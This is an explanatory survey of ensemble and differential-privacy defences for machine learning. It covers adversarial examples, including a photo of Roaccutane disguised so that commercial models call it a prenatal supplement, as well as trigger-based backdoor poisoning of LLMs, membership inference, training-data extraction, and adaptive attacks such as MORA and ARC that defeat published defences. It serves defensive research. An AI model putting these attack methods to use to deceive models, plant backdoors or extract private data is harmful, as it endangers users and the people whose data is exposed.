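# Ensemble methods and differential privacy as defences for machine learning systems

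## The attacks and the two defences

Ensemble methods and differential privacy are two techniques for protecting machine learning systems against attackers who try to fool them, corrupt them or learn secrets from them. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of training records, and the finished model then handles new inputs. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called its members, so an attacker has to fool or corrupt more than one. Differential privacy (DP) adds randomness to training so that no single record can change the resulting model much.

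Neither method began as a defence for machine learning. The statistician Leo Breiman published bagging, the classic ensemble method, in 1996 to make predictions more accurate. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) traces DP to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, which dealt with databases that hold confidential records and publish statistics about them.

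Attacks on learned systems are older than today's neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the first publication to 2004, when researchers got spam past email filters by editing the messages. They also insist on stating a threat model, a practice from computer security that much of the later work neglected. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, can do and knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

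### Four attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The attacker controls only the input. For years the standard example was a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled a gibbon, and critics reasonably asked why such mistakes mattered. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) give an example with more serious consequences. They altered the pixels in a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that a model would process it as a picture of Natalben, a prenatal supplement. When they asked whether the medicine was safe in pregnancy, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and two other models each answered yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning.

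Zhang and colleagues had no access to the weights of any of these models. They used several public image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and adjusted the photograph until its numbers were close to those of the supplement. The perturbation size, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, was 32 steps on a 255-step scale for each pixel value. This was four times their usual limit; pictures with prominent lettering were harder to disguise.

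An attack in this setting succeeds if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and a person looking at the picture notices nothing wrong. Success also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or will accept any. In a test with 90 altered photographs of celebrities, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but they named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

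*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why small changes to a model's inputs can have large effects on its output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every input by a small amount s, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total then changes by s × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and shifts of 0.01, the total changes by 10, although nobody would notice any single shift. The paper argues that neural networks, although not linear like this model, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

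Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds, removes or alters training records to change what the model learns. The attacker need not interact with the model afterwards, except perhaps to send it a prepared input. Some attackers want to ruin the model's overall accuracy, some want it to misjudge one particular input, and some want to plant a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models they trained from scratch. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

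Souly and colleagues found that 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not. That number sufficed at every model size they tried, from 600 million weights to 13 billion, although the largest models learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a mild form of damage, because they could measure it during training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

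The remaining two attacks target the data and don't change the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. In 2008, before anyone tried this on neural networks, geneticists showed that statistics about a mixture of many people's DNA could reveal whether a given person had contributed to it (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*).

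Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to classifiers. A classifier typically returns a probability for each possible label, and the pattern of these probabilities tends to differ between records it trained on and records it did not. To learn this difference, Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models that imitated the target. They had chosen the shadow models' training data, so they knew which records were members and could train another model to tell the two groups apart. Against a model trained on hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on an even split of members and non-members. The attack is far from certain about any one patient, but membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital built a model from patients with a particular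 disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train it also learns that person's diagnosis.

Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text or images it was trained on. The attacker controls the prompts and succeeds when the model produces a passage that matches the training data word for word, or very nearly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then selected samples to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than a comparison model did. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates chosen this way were verbatim training text. One contained a real person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Selecting the samples is a membership inference attack on the model's own output, so a defence that defeats membership inference should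 make extraction harder too.

Models much newer than GPT-2 can still reproduce their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening words of a novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 returned 70.3%. The book is an extreme case, presumably because so many copies and quotations of it circulate. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

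### Ensembles and differential privacy

Bagging is a typical way to build an ensemble. Breiman drew many random samples from one training set, with replacement, so a sample could repeat some records and omit others. He trained one member on each sample and combined their outputs by voting for categories and averaging for numbers. Modern classifiers score every category, so their outputs can be combined by either method, and the two can give different results.

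Majority voting suits a defender who fears that a few ensemble members are wholly corrupt, because each member has one vote however extreme its score. Averaging takes account of the members' confidence, which helps when many of them are slightly wrong but allows one wildly wrong member to change the result. For example, three members might score whether a medicine is unsafe, when the right answer is "unsafe". If two give scores of 0.55 and 0.60 and an attacker has lowered the third's score to 0.02, "unsafe" wins the vote by two to one, but the average is 0.39 and the ensemble answers "safe". If the attacker has instead lowered two members' scores to 0.48 and the third stays at 0.95, the vote goes to "safe", but the average of 0.64 still gives the right answer.

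Neither method helps if all the members fail together. If an attack fools each of three members 20% of the time, independently, it fools a majority of them 10.4% of the time. If the same inputs fool all three, the figure stays at 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that one adversarial example often fools models with different designs and different training data, and that averaging models gave no significant protection. Zhang and colleagues relied on this in their attack on the Roaccutane photograph, which they prepared on public encoders and used against models they could not inspect.

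A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of producing any given model. Someone who studies the finished model therefore cannot tell with confidence whether a particular record was in the data. The procedure adds random noise during training, enough to hide the effect of one record but not so much that it obscures the patterns many records share.

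Those shared patterns remain visible and can still harm people. Karmitsa and colleagues mention a smoker whose insurance becomes more expensive after a study links smoking to disease. Differential privacy does not prevent this harm, which occurs whether or not the smoker's record is in the study.

Researchers have built a number of defences from these two ideas, sometimes from both at once, and each had a particular attack in view.

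| Defence | How it limits influence | Designed against |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble whose members make different mistakes | An input that fools one member should fail on the others | Adversarial examples |
| Ensemble whose members learn from separate data | A poisoned record reaches only one member, which has one vote | Poisoning |
| Randomized smoothing | One model classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the most common answer wins | Adversarial examples |
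| DP-SGD (DP training by gradient descent) | Training caps each example's effect on the weights and adds noise | Membership inference, training data extraction |
| PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) | Models trained on separate private data label public examples by a noisy vote | Membership inference, training data extraction |

### What counts as evidence that a defence works

Nearly every test of a defence against adversarial examples measures both clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on inputs altered by the strongest attack tried, at a stated perturbation size. The gap between them can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a type of network that misread fewer than 1% of ordinary handwritten digits, but 89.4% after an attack that took a single step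 of calculation and changed each pixel by at most a quarter of its range.

Robust accuracy is measured against the strongest attack tried, and a better attack can only lower it. A published figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst possible attacker. How close that bound is to the true value depends on how hard the testers tried to break the model, and defenders have an obvious incentive to test less thoroughly.

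Gradient masking is the best-known way for a defence to appear more robust in tests than it is. Most attacks follow the gradient, which means they calculate the direction of change in each pixel that would increase the model's error and move that way. Gradient masking makes these attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. A majority vote masks the gradient more or less by accident. A tiny change to one pixel almost never flips a member's vote, so the vote count stays the same, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the vote will instead follow the gradient of the members' averaged scores, which change smoothly, and may well find an input that flips the votes too.

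An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a long series of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. One group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. Another group used approximate gradients to break several defences that relied on masking the true ones.

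Testing a defence only against attacks that ignore it shows little about how well it works. The designers knew those attacks when they built the defence, and they probably kept adjusting it until the attacks failed. A real attacker acts after the defence is built and can adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually test altered images in private, through a paid interface or a spare account, and release only the one that works. Attackers can also adapt to privacy defences. A defender might hide a classifier's probabilities and return only its top label, but Vassilev and colleagues describe membership inference attacks that need only the label.

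A defender can escape this contest with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. For the linear model described earlier, the proof takes one line. If no input may shift by more than s, the total cannot move by more than s × m × n, so a prediction whose total is further than that from the decision threshold is safe from every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. Proofs for neural networks are much harder to produce, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation, and that some methods certify only part of the test inputs. A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

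The DP guarantee offers similar protection for privacy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the definition of DP immediately implies an upper limit on the success of any membership inference attack. This limit can be loose, though, because developers who want accurate models often settle for a weak guarantee.

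## Training models to make different mistakes

An adversarial example transfers when it is prepared on one model and also fools another. Transfer is the main obstacle to using an ensemble as a defence, and attackers who cannot see a model's weights rely on it. They train a surrogate model on similar data, use its gradient to alter an image, and submit the image to the target.

### Why attacks transfer

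One explanation for why models make the same mistakes is their training data. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on a conjecture by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who divided the patterns in image datasets into robust and non-robust features. Robust features are recognisable to people and survive small changes to the pixels. Non-robust features are meaningless to people, and a small change can destroy or reverse them, but they correlate with the correct label, so a model that uses them classifies more ordinary images correctly. Models trained on the same dataset tend to learn much the same non-robust features, so an attacker who manipulates those features to fool one model can fool the others too.

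*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes transfer geometrically. For any image, the alterations that fool a given model fill a large region of the space of possible alterations. Two models' regions probably overlap, and any alteration in the overlap fools both models. A defender could try to shrink each region, but this is hard and tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The defender could instead move the regions apart without shrinking them, so that each member of the ensemble remains easy to fool but no single alteration fools many of them.

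If the members fail independently, a majority vote gets safer as the ensemble grows. Suppose an attack fools each of three members 30% of the time. Exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% and all three with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%, so the attack succeeds 21.6% of the time. With five members the success rate falls to 16.3%, and with nine to 9.9%. If the members always fail together, the rate stays at 30% however many there are.

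The vote can fail more often than it would if all three members failed on the same attacks, because an attack only needs to fool two of them. If every successful attack fooled exactly two members, with the failures spread evenly, each member would still fail only 30% of the time, but the vote would fail 45% of the time.

The figure of 21.6% describes an attacker who prepares an alteration without regard to the members and hopes that it fools two of them. An attacker who knows the ensemble can instead search for an alteration that fools all the members at once, usually by adding up their losses (a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is) and following the gradient of the total. Even a crude search would do well. If each alteration of an image had an independent 21.6% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 91% of the time. Low transfer between members is therefore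 good evidence that the ensemble resists an attacker who works on some other model, but much weaker evidence that it resists one who works on the ensemble itself.

### Three training methods

Ordinary ensemble training minimises the sum of the members' losses. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that a member gives to the correct label. Each term in the sum depends on only one member, so training the members together is equivalent to training each alone. Between 2019 and 2020, three groups proposed ways to link the members' training.

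All three tested their methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and mainly used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for the ensemble members. They reported perturbation sizes for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, 0.01 is between two and three, and 0.03 is about eight.

**Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP).** Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members to agree on the right label and disagree about the wrong ones. For each training image they take a member's list of probabilities, delete the entry for the correct label, and rescale what remains to length 1. These lists form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is D = det(MᵀM), the squared volume that the lists span. With two members, D is simply 1 − c², where c is the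 cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if the members never give probability to the same wrong label. The training loss is

sum of the members' cross-entropies − α × H − β × log D.

H is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. Pang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.5. They prove that the diversity term achieves nothing without the entropy term, because cross-entropy alone pushes each member to put all its probability on the correct label, leaving none to distribute differently among the wrong ones. With both terms, the ideal solution for three members and ten labels gives each member its own three wrong labels. Given a picture of a dog, all three might assign "dog" a probability of 0.7, while one divides the rest among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and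 the last among bird, deer and horse. An attack that pushes one member towards "ship" should then have less effect on the others.

Pang and colleagues reported that three members trained this way classified 48.4% of images correctly at perturbation size 0.01, against 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. With five members the advantage was much smaller, 44.2% against 37.4%. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the allowed perturbation size whenever a step takes it outside. The attack used only ten steps, which turned out to matter a great deal. The three-member ensemble's accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 93.2% to 93.4%, although each member alone was less accurate.

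**Gradient alignment loss (GAL).** Kariyappa and Qureshi worked on the gradients directly. The gradient of a member's loss with respect to the image is the direction in which a small alteration hurts that member most. If two members' gradients point the same way, one alteration hurts both. If the gradients point in opposite directions, an alteration that hurts one member helps the other, at least for small steps. The cosine of the angle between two gradients captures this, running from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The training loss is

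average of the members' cross-entropies + λ × log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

where the sum covers every pair of members a and b, and gₐ and g_b are their gradients. The pair with the most similar gradients contributes most to the sum, so training concentrates on separating that pair. Kariyappa and Qureshi set λ to 0.5. They also had to change the members' internal design, because a common component (the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input) filled the gradients with zeros and left training with too little to adjust.

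Geometry limits what this term can achieve. Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but three cannot all be exactly opposite to one another. The lowest cosine that every pair can have at once is −0.5 for three gradients and about −0.14 for eight, which is close to a right angle.

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only against transfer attacks. They attacked five-member ensembles using adversarial examples made on a surrogate ensemble of the same design, trained on the same data. At perturbation size 0.03, the strongest of five attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-20 models and to 50.0% for one trained with GAL. Training with GAL lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 88.9% to 84.0%.

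**DVERGE.** Yang and colleagues objected that varied outputs and varied gradients are only indirect signs of what matters, which is whether the members share weaknesses. Their method exposes each member's weaknesses and trains the others not to share them:

1. Pick two training images at random, say a cat and a truck.
2. Alter the truck, within a set perturbation size, until one of the internal layers of member j responds to it almost as it responds to the cat. To a person the picture is still a truck, but member j now tends to see a cat. The alteration consists largely of the non-robust features that member j associates with cats.
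3. Train every other member to label the altered picture "truck".
4. Do the same for each member in turn, and repeat with new images.

Their first idea for a loss was each member's cross-entropy minus a measure of its diversity from the others, namely how badly each does on pictures altered to fool another. That measure has no upper limit, so training could increase it forever at the expense of everything else. They replaced it with the instruction in step 3, and then dropped the cross-entropy on unaltered images as well, because a slightly altered truck already teaches a member about trucks. What remains as the loss for member i is

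Σ (over all j ≠ i) of member i's cross-entropy on the picture altered to fool member j, with its true label.

DVERGE resembles adversarial training, except that each model learns from attacks on the other members of the ensemble rather than on itself. It can keep weaknesses of its own, including non-robust features that help its clean accuracy, as long as the other members don't share them. DVERGE also needs about as much computation as adversarial training. An ensemble of three took 10.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 1 hour for an ordinary ensemble, 2 for ADP and 7.5 for GAL.

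Yang and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples transferred between members of three-model ensembles at perturbation size 0.03. Of the images that fooled one DVERGE member, 3% to 6% fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. In the GAL ensemble, two of the members shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples. However, in one DVERGE ensemble of five, trained with larger alterations than usual, 79% of the examples made on one member fooled another, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

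They then tested complete ensembles of three, five and eight members, averaging the members' probabilities. In the transfer tests, each image had 30 altered versions, made with several surrogates and attack methods, and counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

| Accuracy (%) with 3 / 5 / 8 members | Ordinary | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.9 / 93.9 / 94.4 | 92.8 / 93.2 / 93.4 | 88.3 / 91.1 / 92.4 | 91.3 / 91.9 / 91.1 |
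| Transfer from ordinary ensembles, size 0.03 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 39.8 / 33.3 / 21.7 | 51.0 / 55.0 / 65.0 |
| Transfer from ensembles trained the same way, size 0.03 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.4 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 13.8 / 9.2 / 5.4 | 23.8 / 26.7 / 32.0 |
| White-box attack, size 0.01 | 1.1 / 1.8 / 2.8 | 9.3 / 11.2 / 12.7 | 9.3 / 32.2 / 38.8 | 37.4 / 47.7 / 56.5 |

Adding members to an ordinary ensemble did not change its robustness to transfer attacks, as one would expect if the members make the same mistakes. Adding members to DVERGE improved its results in every test on altered images. With GAL, a larger ensemble did better against white-box attacks but worse against transfer attacks, possibly because more gradients are harder to keep pointing in different directions.

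ADP did far worse here than in its original tests, and one result looks like gradient masking. At perturbation size 0.02, an ADP ensemble of eight models kept 4.9% accuracy against white-box attacks but only 0.4% against transferred ones. An attacker who knows the weights can also use images made on another model, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as a transferred one. The white-box test evidently missed some adversarial examples.

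### Attacks on the whole ensemble

Some researchers had doubted the idea before any of these methods appeared. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They designed an adaptive attack on each of three combined defences and looked for the smallest distortion that would succeed, rather than counting successes at a fixed perturbation size. They measured distortion as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A good combination should force the attacker to distort the image much more than its best component does alone.

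One of the defences, feature squeezing, classifies an image three times: as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, He and colleagues fooled it with every image they tried, though this took 23.3% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination took less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone, which is odd because an image that passes the combined check should generally fool its components too. Presumably their search against colour reduction alone had missed some subtler alterations.

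He et al. also attacked an ensemble of specialists, in which one network classifies all ten digits and twenty others each classify only a subset. The designers assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together. To do so, He et al. added up the losses of those networks and minimised the total. Every attempt again succeeded, with all the relevant networks outputting the same wrong digit, which the attackers had picked at random. The attack needed 81.2% more distortion than one on a single network.

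The remaining combination used three detectors of adversarial examples designed by different groups, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Evading all three took 60% more distortion than fooling an undefended network, but the changes were still too small to see. Transfer between detectors also helped the attacker, since images made to evade one detector evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

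He and colleagues used samples of only about 100 images, and the defences they attacked were not trained for diversity the way ADP, GAL and DVERGE are. An increase of 60% or 81% is also not negligible. But none of the combinations came close to stopping an attacker who included all the components in one calculation.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences, including ADP. They searched each paper and its code for reasons the original tests might have failed, and reduced each defence's accuracy to well below what its designers had claimed. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence.

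Another of the 13 was also an ensemble. Each member learned to sort the labels into two groups, using a different random grouping, and the pattern of their answers identified the label, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message. Its designers reported almost 40% accuracy at perturbation size 0.5, which should have warned them that something was wrong. A change of 0.5 can turn every pixel of every image the same grey, and no classifier can tell identical grey squares apart. Tramèr and colleagues removed some calculations that made the gradients unreliable, aimed the attack at each wrong label in turn, and reduced the accuracy to 5% at size 0.031.

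The most thorough test of diversity training is *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022), a later attack designed for ensembles in general. Yu, Gao and Xu identified two reasons why standard attacks make these defences look stronger than they are. First, converting scores to probabilities flattens the gradient when a member is very confident. Second, if training has pushed the members' gradients apart, they partly cancel when added together, so a standard attack makes little progress even where adversarial examples exist.

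They also noticed that an attacker can fool the ensemble without fooling most of its members. A defence that stops attacks from transferring to most members can therefore still fail. For example, an ensemble of three might average raw scores to choose between two labels. A member's margin is its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, so a positive margin means that the member is right. If the margins are +1, +1 and −3, two of the three members are right, but the average is −1/3 and the ensemble is wrong. Averaging probabilities instead limits each member's influence, because no margin can fall below −1, but one badly fooled member can still outweigh two that are narrowly right. In experiments with eight members, fooling three could be enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two could be enough when it averaged raw scores.

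MORA ("model-reweighing attack") weights each ensemble member at every step by how much a small change in that member's margin would change the ensemble's margin. Members that could change the result get more weight, and members that are already wrong get zero, so that the attack no longer targets them. The attack then follows a mixture of the members' weighted gradients and the gradient of the ensemble's overall prediction. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so MORA substitutes a smooth approximation.

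Yu and colleagues ran the attack at perturbation size 0.01 on ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles that the methods' designers had released, and combined the members' outputs in three ways.

| Robust accuracy (%) under MORA with 3 / 5 / 8 members | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 16.1 / 27.4 | 25.3 / 39.5 / 55.6 |
| Majority vote | 0.3 / 0.6 / 1.7 | 0.4 / 12.3 / 20.2 | 22.9 / 34.5 / 46.1 |
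| Averaged raw scores | 0.2 / 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 19.4 / 30.7 | 36.8 / 49.6 / 60.5 |

ADP had no accuracy left. Plain PGD had already reduced the three-member ensemble to 6.0% accuracy when run for 500 steps instead of the ten that Pang and colleagues used. GAL lost most of its white-box accuracy with three members and kept some with eight. The size of DVERGE's loss depends on the baseline. Yu and colleagues compare their measurements with "nominal" accuracies of 47% to 60%, which are higher than the white-box figures that Yang and colleagues had published. Against the published figures, DVERGE lost about 12 percentage points with three members, 8 with five and 1 with eight.

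The majority vote did surprisingly badly, given that an attacker has to fool at least half the members to defeat it. One plausible reason is that a vote ignores how confident each member is. An attacker only has to push four of the eight members just far enough to make them wrong, however confident the other four are.

### The gains that remained

DVERGE clearly helps against attackers who prepare their images on a model other than the target. At perturbation size 0.03, images made on ordinary ensembles fooled undefended ensembles every time, whereas DVERGE still classified 51% to 65% of them correctly. An attacker who knows that the target uses DVERGE can train a separate DVERGE ensemble and prepare images on that, which cuts the accuracy by about half, to between 24% and 32%. This attacker needs similar training data and some computing time, but no access to the target's weights. A company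 that publishes its training method gives such an attacker most of what they would otherwise lack.

DVERGE helps less against attackers who know the ensemble's weights, and only when they alter the image very slightly. An ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept about 56% accuracy at perturbation size 0.01, compared with less than 3% for an ordinary ensemble. At 0.03, the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy fell to 10.7% under the white-box attack that Yang and colleagues used. Ensembles of adversarially trained members kept roughly 49% in the same test but were less accurate on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues expected DVERGE to fall behind here because it rearranges the members' weaknesses without removing them, and an attacker who may change the image more can exploit several at once.

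All these figures come from testing small image classifiers against attacks published by 2022. They are upper bounds on robustness, whereas voting over noisy copies can provide certificates.

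## Random choice, internal votes and hardened members

The ensembles trained for diversity run every input through all their members, so an attacker who knows the weights can calculate exactly how the ensemble will respond. If the defender instead picks one member at random for each query, the attacker has to prepare an image without knowing which model will classify it.

### Picking a member at random

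Rafael Pinot and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2020. They trained two classifiers in sequence and gave each a fixed probability of handling a query. The method needs no more computation per query than a single model, because only one classifier handles each query. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to improve robustness by 15% over adversarial training of a single model. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested the same defence with a different attack and found a loss of 20% instead.

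The earlier test had used a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the members' average loss. This is a sensible way to attack an ensemble that averages its members' predictions, but it is poorly suited to random choice. When one member decides alone, an alteration's chance of success is the probability of choosing a member it fools, however narrowly the others got the answer right. The average loss rises even when members only get closer to an error, so following it can lead the attacker to an image that brings every member close to an error but fools none of them.

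Suppose members A and B are equally likely to handle a query and each is right by a margin of 0.9. The attacker can move the image a straight-line distance of up to 1. Moving in one direction lowers A's margin by the distance moved, and moving at right angles to it does the same to B's. The alteration that maximises the average cross-entropy divides the movement equally between the two directions. Both margins fall by 0.71, to 0.19, and both members still answer correctly. If the attacker instead moves the whole distance in the first direction, A's margin falls to −0.1 and the ensemble gets the image wrong half the time. A tester who used only the average loss would report 100% robust accuracy on this image instead of the true 50%.

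Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC ("attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), takes the members one at a time. For each member, it calculates the smallest push in that member's own direction that will fool that member after the push is added to the alteration so far and the total is scaled back to the allowed size. The search is greedy and keeps a change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear members and two labels, meaning roughly that it finds a damaging alteration whenever one exists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, also defeated the 2020 defence with attacks they designed for it.

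A random choice between two models can be less robust than one adversarially trained model, but only if at least one of the two is weaker than that model. No single alteration can hurt the ensemble more than a separate, ideal alteration for each member would, so a random choice is always at least as robust as its members are on average. The attacker can, however, concentrate on the weaker member. If both members are equally likely to answer and every attack succeeds against one of them, robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however good the other is.

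Random choice also gives the attacker a new chance with each submission. If the system picks one of two members with equal probability each time, an image that fools only one of them has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five submissions. This matters a great deal if the attacker can keep uploading the same file, but little if they have only one chance, as with a doctored photograph in a passport application.

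A newer defence aims to increase the number of queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train each member on a different subset of the input features and answer each query with a random selection of members. They favour features that an existing classifier relies on heavily and that small amounts of noise barely disturb. They assume an attacker who sees only the final label and tries to send as few queries as possible, and they measure robustness by the number of queries needed for evasion. They report a significant improvement on synthetic data. However, the attack they assume, multi-line search, comes from earlier work on convex classifiers and does not account for the random selection. An adaptive attacker could submit each trial input several times and use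 the most common answer. The random selection would then increase the number of queries needed but probably not prevent the attack.

### Voting inside one network

Separate members are expensive, and a network already contains several partial opinions about an image, since each of its layers produces its own description. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in 2024, collects votes from these layers. It works in three steps:

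1. Make several copies of the image, shrink each to a different resolution, add random noise, enlarge it to the original size and add noise again. The network receives all the copies together as one input.
2. Attach a small linear classifier to each of several layers, so that each layer gives every label a score.
3. Combine the layers' scores using a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from determining the result. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves the layer's top label at 0 and the others below 0. Then, for each label, it subtracts the highest score across the layers from every layer's score. Finally, it keeps only the third-highest score for each label and picks the label whose remaining score is highest.

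For example, suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" scores of 5 and 3, 4 and 3, and 4 and 2, and an attacker has driven a fourth layer's scores to 0 and 20. The averages are 3.25 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", so averaging gives the wrong answer. After the first subtraction, the scores for "cat" are 0, 0, 0 and −20, and those for "dog" are −2, −1, −2 and 0. The highest score for each label is already 0, so the second subtraction changes nothing. The third-highest scores are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

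The defence needed no adversarial training, ran in a single pass through the network and kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks. They also ran an attack with no limit on the perturbation size, starting from a blank image and aiming for a label such as "cat". The resulting image had recognisably cat-like features. Attacks on robust models often produce such features, so the result suggested that an attacker could follow the gradients, in which case masking would not explain the defence's good results.

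Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradients were misleading after all. In one check, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure this defence. They also plotted the loss around an image and found that the random noise made it so spiky that an attack following the local slope would soon get stuck.

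Researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average to test what it contributed, and robust accuracy dropped. The drop could have meant that CrossMax was making the network more robust or merely hiding its weaknesses. To find out which, the researchers prepared adversarial images on the averaging version and tested them on the full defence. These images fooled the full defence much more often than images prepared on it directly. CrossMax was therefore masking the gradients, probably because it discards most of the layers' scores and can switch abruptly from one layer to another.

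The remaining improvements were routine. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues dealt with the noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique from 2018. They trained the defence using its released code and attacked 100 test images at perturbation size 8/255 (about 0.031). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
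|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

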